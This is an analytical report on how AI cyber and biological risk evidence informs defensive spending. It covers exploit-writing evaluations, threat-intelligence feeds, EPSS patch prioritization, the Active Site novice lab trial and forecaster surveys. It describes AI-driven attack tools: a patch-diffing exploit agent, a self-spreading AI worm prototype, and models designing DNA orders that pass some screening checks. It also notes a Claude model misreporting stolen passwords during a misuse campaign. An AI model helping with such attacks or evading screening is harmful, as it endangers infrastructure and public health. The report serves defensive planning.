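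Halstead and Righetti surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked what would happen if openly available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. Under that scenario, the median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41 percent, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold, to 15 percent. Respondents also expected worms to cause $10 billion to $15 billion in losses a year without better AI. Halstead and Righetti find this implausible because worms have historically cost about $1 billion a year, and they put more weight on their own risk model, in which the new capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

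Evaluators can't rule out that AI has already reached that level. Mythos wrote an exploit that takes full control of a machine remotely without any action by its user. But the exploit targets FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on far fewer than the 10 million machines that Halstead and Righetti's definition requires. Experts with large computing budgets also produced that result, while the definition concerns moderately skilled hackers. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a Mythos-level model might meet the definition if someone released it openly and without safeguards. Most of their survey respondents had expected AI to take until about 2030 or later to reach that level.

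A threat model that focuses on one bottleneck can miss ways around it. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that rewrite their own code after release. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers described an AI-driven worm that could target any known software flaw, and their prototype spread across a test network without human help, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). Such a worm might not need an elite exploit if enough machines remain unpatched.

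An attack on the power grid has no comparable bottleneck. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Attackers would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, either to damage critical equipment or to set off a cascading blackout and keep it going. If a plan required 50 successful intrusions, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, all 50 would succeed about once in 200 attempts. Showing that a model could help with one intrusion would therefore be weak evidence that it could help cause a national blackout.

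GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions. AI that let less skilled groups carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other areas first. The leading states may already be capable of one, but they have reason to fear retaliation. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look much easier and may be a more useful threshold. A strong result on an exploit-writing test therefore gives the state official good reason to speed up patching and protect backups, but little reason to prepare for a nationwide blackout.

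### Why defenders should still want evaluations

Evaluations are often cheap and easy to repeat. The several hundred exploit attempts with Opus 4.6 cost about $4,000, and running the same task on Mythos was enough to show how much had changed. Murray and colleagues found that getting estimates from human experts took weeks or months. Trials that measure uplift, or how much better people perform with AI help than with ordinary resources, are expensive, and no one could run a realistic one on a leading state's hackers.

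Developers can also run evaluations before a model is widely available. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organizations that defend software, so they could look for flaws before attackers had the same help. Most of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate open release. Several doubted four months was long enough, since defenders may have more flaws to fix than they can handle.

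Defenders can act directly on some evaluation findings. Mythos wrote working demonstrations of attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it takes two weeks to three months for 90 percent of users of widely used software to install a patch. A utility that still patches every quarter can use that comparison to decide to patch sooner, even if it doesn't know who might attack it.

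An insensitive test can still be worth buying if it is cheap. The evaluation of threat C reduced the official's expected loss by only 1. If it cost 0.2, that would be a reduction of 5 for each unit spent, compared with 1.56 for the 70 percent forecasts and 0.8 for extra hardening. The official would still need most of the budget for other things, because repeating the test wouldn't find what it missed the first time.

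## How much does intelligence about real attackers improve defensive choices?

Evaluators can show that an AI model is able to write an exploit, but planners also need to know which weaknesses attackers are using now. The best-measured benefit of threat intelligence is in deciding which software flaws to fix first. According to its developers, the leading prediction system lets defenders fix the same share of exploited flaws with about an eighth of the work. It does less well on newly disclosed flaws and can't help with flaws that attackers exploit before it has made a prediction about them.

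### How investigators learn about AI misuse

AI companies monitor how customers use their models, investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and sometimes publish what they found. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In the Chinese espionage campaign it disclosed that November, the attackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic's investigators could also see that Claude had sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, which an outsider would have struggled to discover.

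Security firms learn about attacks from customers who call them after a break-in, from monitoring software, from honeypots (decoy computers that attract attackers), and from attackers' mistakes. For example, Google's threat intelligence group found an AI attack system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The system, called exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate this work without a person involved.

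Government agencies can add secret intelligence and reports from victims. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool meant for security testing, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and others since at least August.

Google's analysts found that attackers with AI tools still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but work much faster. Such findings, like the August advisory on Siemens controllers, rarely point to a new kind of defense.

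### What the reports miss

Investigators can report only the misuse they detect. The exploit_agent system used models from several AI companies and others that ran locally. Each company could have seen only the requests to its own model, and none could have seen requests to the local models. Google notes that current AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers.

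Trends in these reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. If 100 criminals misuse a model each year and the company catches 20 of them one year and 40 the next, reported misuse will double even though only detection has changed. The security firm VulnCheck counted 20 percent more exploited flaws in 2024 than in 2023, but attributed the increase partly to new sources of reports (Hurley, 2025).

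The reports also lag behind events. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it two months later, and the FBI warned about ARTEX about three months after the first known attacks. In the three-threat example, suppose the 70 percent forecasts arrived too late to use in half the years. The official would fall back on broad hardening in those years. The value of the forecasts would then drop from 7.8 to 3.9, slightly less than the value of the extra hardening.

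Most publishers of threat intelligence have something to sell. A security firm gains customers when people fear attacks, while an AI company wants to look vigilant without making its product look dangerous. Their findings may still be correct, but they choose which cases to publish. Other defenders can check technical details, such as the addresses and tools that attackers used, against their own records, so a planner can trust those details more than a firm's statements about overall trends, which are much harder to check.

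### How little the feeds overlap

Many security firms sell feeds, which are continually updated lists of internet addresses, files and other signs of known attackers. "Reading the Tea Leaves" (Vector Guo Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files. Most entries appeared in only one feed, and even the combined feeds included few of the addresses that the researchers saw scanning the internet.

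Xander Bouwman and colleagues studied two leading commercial threat intelligence providers in "A Different Cup of TI?" (2020). Both claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups, but on average only 2.5 to 4 percent of their indicators for those groups overlapped. When both listed the same indicator, one was about a month behind the other on average.

Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and the same method can give a rough estimate of how much each provider misses. If two providers each list 1,000 indicators and have 30 in common, each has found 3 percent of the other's list. If they search independently, each has presumably found about 3 percent of all indicators, so the total would be about 33,000. The real total may be lower, because providers with different customers see different attacks and would overlap less than independent searchers.

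Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. Poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. Most judged the products informally, and they mainly wanted to save their analysts' time. A feed can be worth buying for that reason, but a planner shouldn't assume it will reveal most of the attackers who matter.

More recent counts of exploited flaws differ widely too. Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* reports that VulnCheck found attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published that year. Google counted 127 for the same year. The two firms have different sensors and standards of proof, so a planner who compares one firm's count for this year with the other's for last year could see a trend that doesn't exist.

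### Deciding which flaws to fix

Decisions about software flaws are the best test of what intelligence is worth because defenders decide thousands of times whether to fix a flaw and can later check the results. Organizations had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. (CVE numbers identify flaws in the public register.) Few organizations can assess that many, let alone fix them.

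Defenders have traditionally decided which software flaws to fix first by ranking them on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score describes how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it, but doesn't estimate whether anyone will.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since November 2021. A listing there is strong evidence that attackers use the flaw. But *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found only 1,513 flaws in the catalog, compared with 4,599 in VulnCheck's version. Staff also update CISA's catalog by hand, usually on US working days, so a flaw that attackers start using on a Friday night may not appear for two or three days.

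The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model uses the software's maker, the flaw's age and description, online mentions and any published exploit code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). The scores are free and change daily.

The developers of EPSS judge a patching strategy by three measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the strategy would fix. Efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all flaws that the strategy would fix. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* applies these measures to about 239,000 flaws, using the exploitation observed over the following 30 days. The table also includes the company's separate figures for flaws with CVSS scores of 9 and above. The efficiency figure for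 fixing everything is an estimate derived from the other numbers.

| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 100% | 100% | About 4% |
| Fix flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Fix flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |
| Fix flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

A defender who fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or above would fix about 121,000 flaws to cover three-quarters of the exploited ones. With EPSS, the same coverage would take about 14,000 fixes. Fixing only the flaws in the KEV catalog would take much less effort, but EPSS's developers saw attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws a month, so the catalog's 1,513 flaws could cover at most about 13 percent of them.

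These numbers probably overstate the practical savings, because defenders install updates rather than individual fixes. Microsoft disclosed 1,408 flaws on a single day in 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Empirical Security. A company that installs a Windows update to fix one of them also fixes many others without extra work.

Empirical Security also helps build EPSS and sells related products, and outsiders can't inspect the model or its data. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, calls the process opaque and warns that the people who donate the data and labor could stop at any time. Version 5, released on June 15, 2026, ranked exploited flaws better than version 4 did, scoring 0.633 against 0.514, where a perfect model would score 1. But Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives no new coverage or efficiency figures.

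### A harder test with new flaws

Exploitation is easier for EPSS to predict when attackers have already been using a flaw for years. In the first week of September 2026, honeypots were still recording attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker. Predicting that those attempts will continue is useful but fairly easy.

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran an independent test on new flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and removed any flaw already in CISA's KEV catalog. They then had each method choose 5 percent of the rest and counted how many of its choices CISA added to the catalog in the next 180 days.

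| Flaws published | Later added to the catalog | Chosen by EPSS | Chosen by CVSS | Chosen by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Choosing 5 percent of the 2025 flaws at random would have caught about 2 of the 40, so EPSS was clearly useful. But its coverage was 40 percent rather than 75, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flaws it chose later entered the catalog. The second period has too few cases to show which method was better. CVSS also gave so many flaws a score of 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule (oldest first) decided most of its picks. With a different rule, CVSS could have caught from 1 to 5 of the 11.

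The test used version 4, and the KEV catalog omits many exploited flaws, so the real coverage could be higher or lower. Intelligence can also quickly make prediction unnecessary, because once a flaw is in the catalog, defenders can simply act on the listing. In the same data, CISA listed 130 flaws from the 2025 group within about six months of publication, 70 of them by the seventh day.

Fake exploits may now make it harder to predict which flaws attackers will use. According to *FORGE* (2026), EPSS relies heavily on the existence of exploit code but doesn't verify that the code works, and Google describes large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fakes are now common for high-profile flaws. Empirical Security says EPSS version 5 is better at judging published code, but nobody has yet measured how much the fakes affect its accuracy.

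### When attacks begin within hours

On November 5, 2026, the developers of OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to computers remotely, fixed a flaw affecting some Linux systems. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable machine could log in to certain accounts with any sufficiently long password. The security firm Previdian first recorded an attack less than nine hours after disclosure, as Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure*.

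The usual guides would not have helped defenders much that day. EPSS updates its scores once a day, so its first score for the flaw could easily have come after the first attack. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on Monday, November 9, according to FORSMILE's *【緊急】OpenSSH CVE-2026-123158* (2026). The severity score was 8.1, so a company that fixes everything above 7 would have had the flaw on its list, but a company that starts at 9 would not.

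The nine-hour figure is based on eight attempts seen by Previdian, all from one address and on one sensor, so it doesn't show that most vulnerable machines were under attack by then. Another firm, GreyNoise, saw its first successful break-in about 40 hours after the fix, according to VPNLab.io's *SSHole* (2026). By Monday, criminals who build botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and mine cryptocurrency had joined in, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH*. A company that patched on Friday would probably have been safe, but waiting for the KEV catalog would have been a serious risk.

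Information about the defender's own computers was more useful than information about the attackers. The flaw affected Alpine Linux and a few similar systems, but not Debian, Ubuntu or Fedora. A company with a complete inventory could have learned within minutes whether it had anything to fix, and could have turned off password logins until it installed the patch.

Attacks this fast are common but not yet typical. VulnCheck found that 28.3 percent of the flaws it added to its exploited list in early 2025 were attacked within a day of disclosure, according to Energy Central's *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025*. For the others, defenders had at least a day, and often much longer, to use a prediction.

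### When to patch everything automatically

Automatic patching is the better choice when an extra patch costs less than the average damage it prevents. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 newly disclosed flaws in a year. Attackers will exploit 10 of them after the patches come out, 3 within a day and 7 later. Each of those 10 the company hasn't patched will cost it $100,000.

If the company waits for EPSS scores and fixes the top 6 percent, it might stop three-quarters of the 7 later attacks, or about 5. If it automatically installs every patch within hours, it stops all 10 attacks but installs 940 more patches. This prevents about $475,000 in additional damage, so the extra patches are worth installing if they cost less than about $500 each. That break-even cost would be about $270 if none of the attacks came within the first day, and about $760 if EPSS had the 40 percent coverage that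 Martinuz and Ceravolo measured for new flaws.

Automatic updates for a laptop or web browser cost far less than any of these limits. Updating an industrial controller can cost far more, because it may require shutting down a water plant and testing the equipment. Utilities should therefore automate updates for office computers and internet-facing servers, and use predictions to decide which controllers to take offline for updates first.

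Faulty updates are another risk. In July 2024, an automatic update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies can limit this risk by updating a few machines first, but the longer they test, the longer attackers have to exploit the unpatched machines. Tools like exploit_agent make that delay more dangerous because they can identify the flaw from the patch.

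Patching can't protect the first victims of a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in the first eight months of 2026, or about 88 in total, and 141 exploited flaws of all kinds. If both figures describe the same set of flaws, more than half were zero-days. Defenders need broad hardening against zero-days, such as backups and limits on what a single stolen account can reach.

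### Has AI shifted the balance to attackers?

In August 2026, Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers. Its evidence included its own tests of frontier models and an attack on one customer. In that attack, an intruder using an AI system exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in less than 10 hours (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Unit 42's Sam Rubin estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 10 days. This comparison is based on one case and one expert's estimate, and Palo Alto Networks sells defenses against such attacks.

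Google's data partly support the claim. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, up from 11 a month in 2025. The number it rated high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in those eight months. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public disclosures into exploits more quickly.

Disclosures rose even faster, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, about the same share as the year before. Rapid7, another security firm, found that the number of serious new flaws doubled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed roughly steady at 40. So far, AI has helped people find flaws much more than it has increased the number that attackers exploit, though the backlog of unfixed flaws from efforts such as Anthropic's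 Project Glasswing could give attackers more flaws to exploit.

Counts of exploited flaws can't show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. Better evidence would be the share of attempted break-ins that succeed, how long intruders go unnoticed, and how much their victims lose. If Unit 42 is right, planners should spend more on cybersecurity overall.

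## What has research on AI-assisted biological attack been worth to planners?

Cybersecurity planners can check thousands of past predictions against what attackers later did. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics, so funders have paid for expert surveys, a laboratory trial and tests of how well biologists work with AI. This research has corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the median forecaster in the main survey lowered their estimate of the yearly risk only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which would change few decisions. Repeating the laboratory trial could still be worth many times its cost to a planner who would buy an expensive defense only if the results were alarming.

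### What experts expected in 2025

For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. At that yearly rate, the chance over a decade would be about 3 percent.

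The researchers then asked how the risk would change if AI models reached certain capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. If AI could do that by early 2026, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent, or about 14 percent over a decade.

Experts thought safeguards could prevent most of the increase. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

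Most experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

By their own answers, experts who thought the virology result was years away should have raised their estimates about fivefold when they learned of it. But when the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, after o3's result, the median was again 0.3 percent. The second group may have thought the test mattered less, or expected the safeguards companies were adding to work. The first group may also have overestimated how much a test score would change their minds. Planners should therefore be cautious about relying on people's predictions of how they will react to future evidence.

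### The Active Site trial

A model that answers virology questions well may still not help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The nonprofit Active Site ran the eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off.

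Participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped a little. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. But the result was strong evidence against a large effect under these conditions. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

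Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest benefit in the partial results. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

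The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could make its result overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more experience or better AI tools. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### How wrong the forecasts were

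The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
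| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's benchmark scores, but here they overestimated how much AI would help people. A planner who raised every AI forecast to correct for past underestimates would have made this error worse. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups of forecasters were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues found the same ranking in more than three-quarters of resampling checks.

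### What later studies added

AI helps novices much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

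One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work. Bad advice from the models also contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and found that the models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also performed worse when prompts were poorly written. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so defenders shouldn't count on inexperience to stop attackers.

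Tests with trained biologists suggest that AI helps them plan but doesn't yet replace rare expertise. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than a control group that had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

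A later exercise tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes five teams that used AI to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. All the teams used AI, so the exercise doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

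These tests involved few people and measured written plans rather than laboratory work, and Anthropic was testing its own products. They still matter to planners because the people most likely to misuse AI successfully may not be novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. A trial of novices shows little about how much AI would help such scientists.

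### How far beliefs moved

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

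The change was small partly because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded. That result would raise the median risk estimate only to 0.7 percent, a little more than double the original. If half the participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3 percent.

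The forecasters' estimates differed from each other far more than the trial changed them. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, so some may have moved toward the group.

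### Which decision changed?

Anthropic made the most visible decision about AI and biological weapons in May 2025, a month before the trial began. It turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. A co-author of the trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the results led several people to lower their risk estimates and that this was helpful for decisions, but didn't identify a decision that changed.

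Anthropic applies safeguards without waiting for proof. In its September system card, the company says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people who have basic training, but it treats the model as if it could. It may also skip expensive studies, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

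The Active Site trial could have been more useful to someone deciding whether to stop paying for a defense. A defense that halves the damage from a $1 trillion outbreak prevents an average of $1.5 billion in damage a year if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, but only $1 billion if the risk is 0.2 percent. A planner who accepted both medians and was paying $1.2 billion a year for the defense would have saved a net $200 million a year, but only by canceling it after the trial.

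### What a repeat trial would be worth

Suppose a similar defense would cost $3 billion a year. At a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, it would prevent $1.5 billion in damage on average and wouldn't be worth buying. At 0.7 percent, it would prevent $3.5 billion, which is $500 million more than it costs. If a repeat trial has a 10 percent chance of raising the planner's estimate to 0.7 percent, and no other result would justify the defense, the trial is worth 10 percent of $500 million, or $50 million a year.

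The other results would have to be slightly reassuring. A planner who starts at 0.3 percent and sees a 10 percent chance of moving to 0.7 percent should otherwise expect to fall to about 0.26 percent, because the possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.3 percent. With these probabilities, the value of the trial depends heavily on the cost of the defense.

| Yearly cost of the defense | Choice without the trial | Choice after the alarming result | Choice after other results | Yearly value of the trial |
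|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Buy | Buy | Buy | 0 |
| $2 billion | Don't buy | Buy | Don't buy | $150 million |
| $3 billion | Don't buy | Buy | Don't buy | $50 million |
| $4 billion | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | 0 |

By comparison, METR reports that the first trial cost $1.9 million. Four people spent more than a year on it, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Because results go out of date quickly, the trial's co-author recommends running one about every six months. Two a year would cost roughly $3.8 million at the original price. In the $3 billion example, that expense would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of the alarming result were above about 0.8 percent.

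The 10 percent chance is an assumption and may be too high. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat, far below the alarming 25 percent. But Rodriguez and colleagues' findings about the older models' mistakes suggest those forecasts could be too low. A trial of the same size would very probably detect a jump to 25 percent.

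A bigger uncertainty is how much an alarming result would raise the planner's estimate. If it rose only to 0.5 percent, the defense would prevent $2.5 billion in damage, less than its annual cost of $3 billion, so the trial would be worth nothing. The trial would also be of little use to planners at either end of the forecasters' range. A planner who starts at 0.005 percent wouldn't buy the defense even if the estimate doubled, and one who starts at 1 percent should buy it without waiting for the trial. The $50 million figure also assumes that the government would buy the defense if the result justified it.

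### Defenses that don't need to wait

A cheap defense may be worth buying at every plausible level of risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that DNA order screening cost $100 million a year and reduced the chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by a tenth. The table compares the damage that screening and the $3 billion defense would prevent in an average year.

| Yearly risk | Basis for the estimate | Damage prevented by screening | Damage prevented by the $3 billion defense |
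|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Median after the trial | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 0.3% | Median before the trial | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 0.7% | Hypothetical repeat with 25% success | $700 million | $3.5 billion |
| 1.5% | 2025 study, if AI matched top virologists | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

Screening is worth more than its cost in every row, so a government that accepts this range has no reason to delay screening for another uplift trial. Screening would cost more than it is worth only if the risk were below 0.1 percent, as some of the forecasters believe. The larger defense is worth its cost only in the last two rows, so whether to buy it depends on what researchers find.

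Planners weighing screening would learn more from studies of how well it works. Gounder points to gaps in US rules on screening. Anthropic found that its models could design DNA orders that pass some screening checks, though they could not reliably design ones that would produce a working virus. At a risk of 0.3 percent, screening that reduced the risk by 2 percent instead of 10 percent would prevent $60 million in damage a year, which is less than it costs.

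Similar doubts apply to safeguards on AI models. The 2025 study's drop from 1.25 to 0.4 percent depends on safeguards being in place and working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters didn't run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Checking whether a filter is on costs far less than a laboratory trial, and the company can fix the problem as soon as it finds it.

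Blocking most biology questions is harder to justify without better evidence, because it also keeps scientists from doing useful work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but continued to restrict areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A laboratory trial with trained biologists could help determine which remaining restrictions are worth keeping, since they lose the most from unnecessary blocks and may be the most capable of misuse.

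## Why do warnings so often fail to produce defensive action?

A forecast, test or intelligence report protects people only if someone acts on it in time. Scholars of intelligence and conflict prevention use the term "warning-response gap" for the failure of credible warnings to produce timely action. Officials may miss a warning, disbelieve it, accept it but do nothing, or respond too late. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the best-documented case involving AI, the main shortage was of people to check and fix the flaws an AI model had found.

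### Four ways a warning can fail

Officials can miss a warning among everything else they receive. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) distinguishes signals, the evidence that points to a coming event, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Before Japan attacked in December 1941, US intelligence had indications that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Buying more reports can make this worse, because every new source adds noise. A security team already sorting through 100,000 new software flaws a year may be more likely to overlook an important one after subscribing to another feed.

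Officials also reject warnings that they have read. American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. Betts (1978) concluded in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts missing the relevant facts. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials disregarded signs of an attack because analysts had played down the chance of war in their finished assessments. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, officials made the opposite mistake, relying on the latest raw reports instead of the analysts' considered judgments.

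Leaders who believe a warning may still do nothing about it. George and Holl (1997) studied this failure in efforts to prevent wars in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Taking a warning seriously forces leaders to make difficult and perhaps unpopular decisions, which gives them a motive to set it aside. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which appears in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on strategic surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling gave more ordinary causes, including procrastination, internal disagreement and dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling. A report that AI can help attack water controllers might go to the manufacturer, the utility, the state and a federal agency, and each could reasonably expect another to deal with it.

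Schelling observed that people tend not to act until they are certain it is time, and that by then it is usually too late. Some defenses take so long to build that a planner who waits for proof won't finish them in time.

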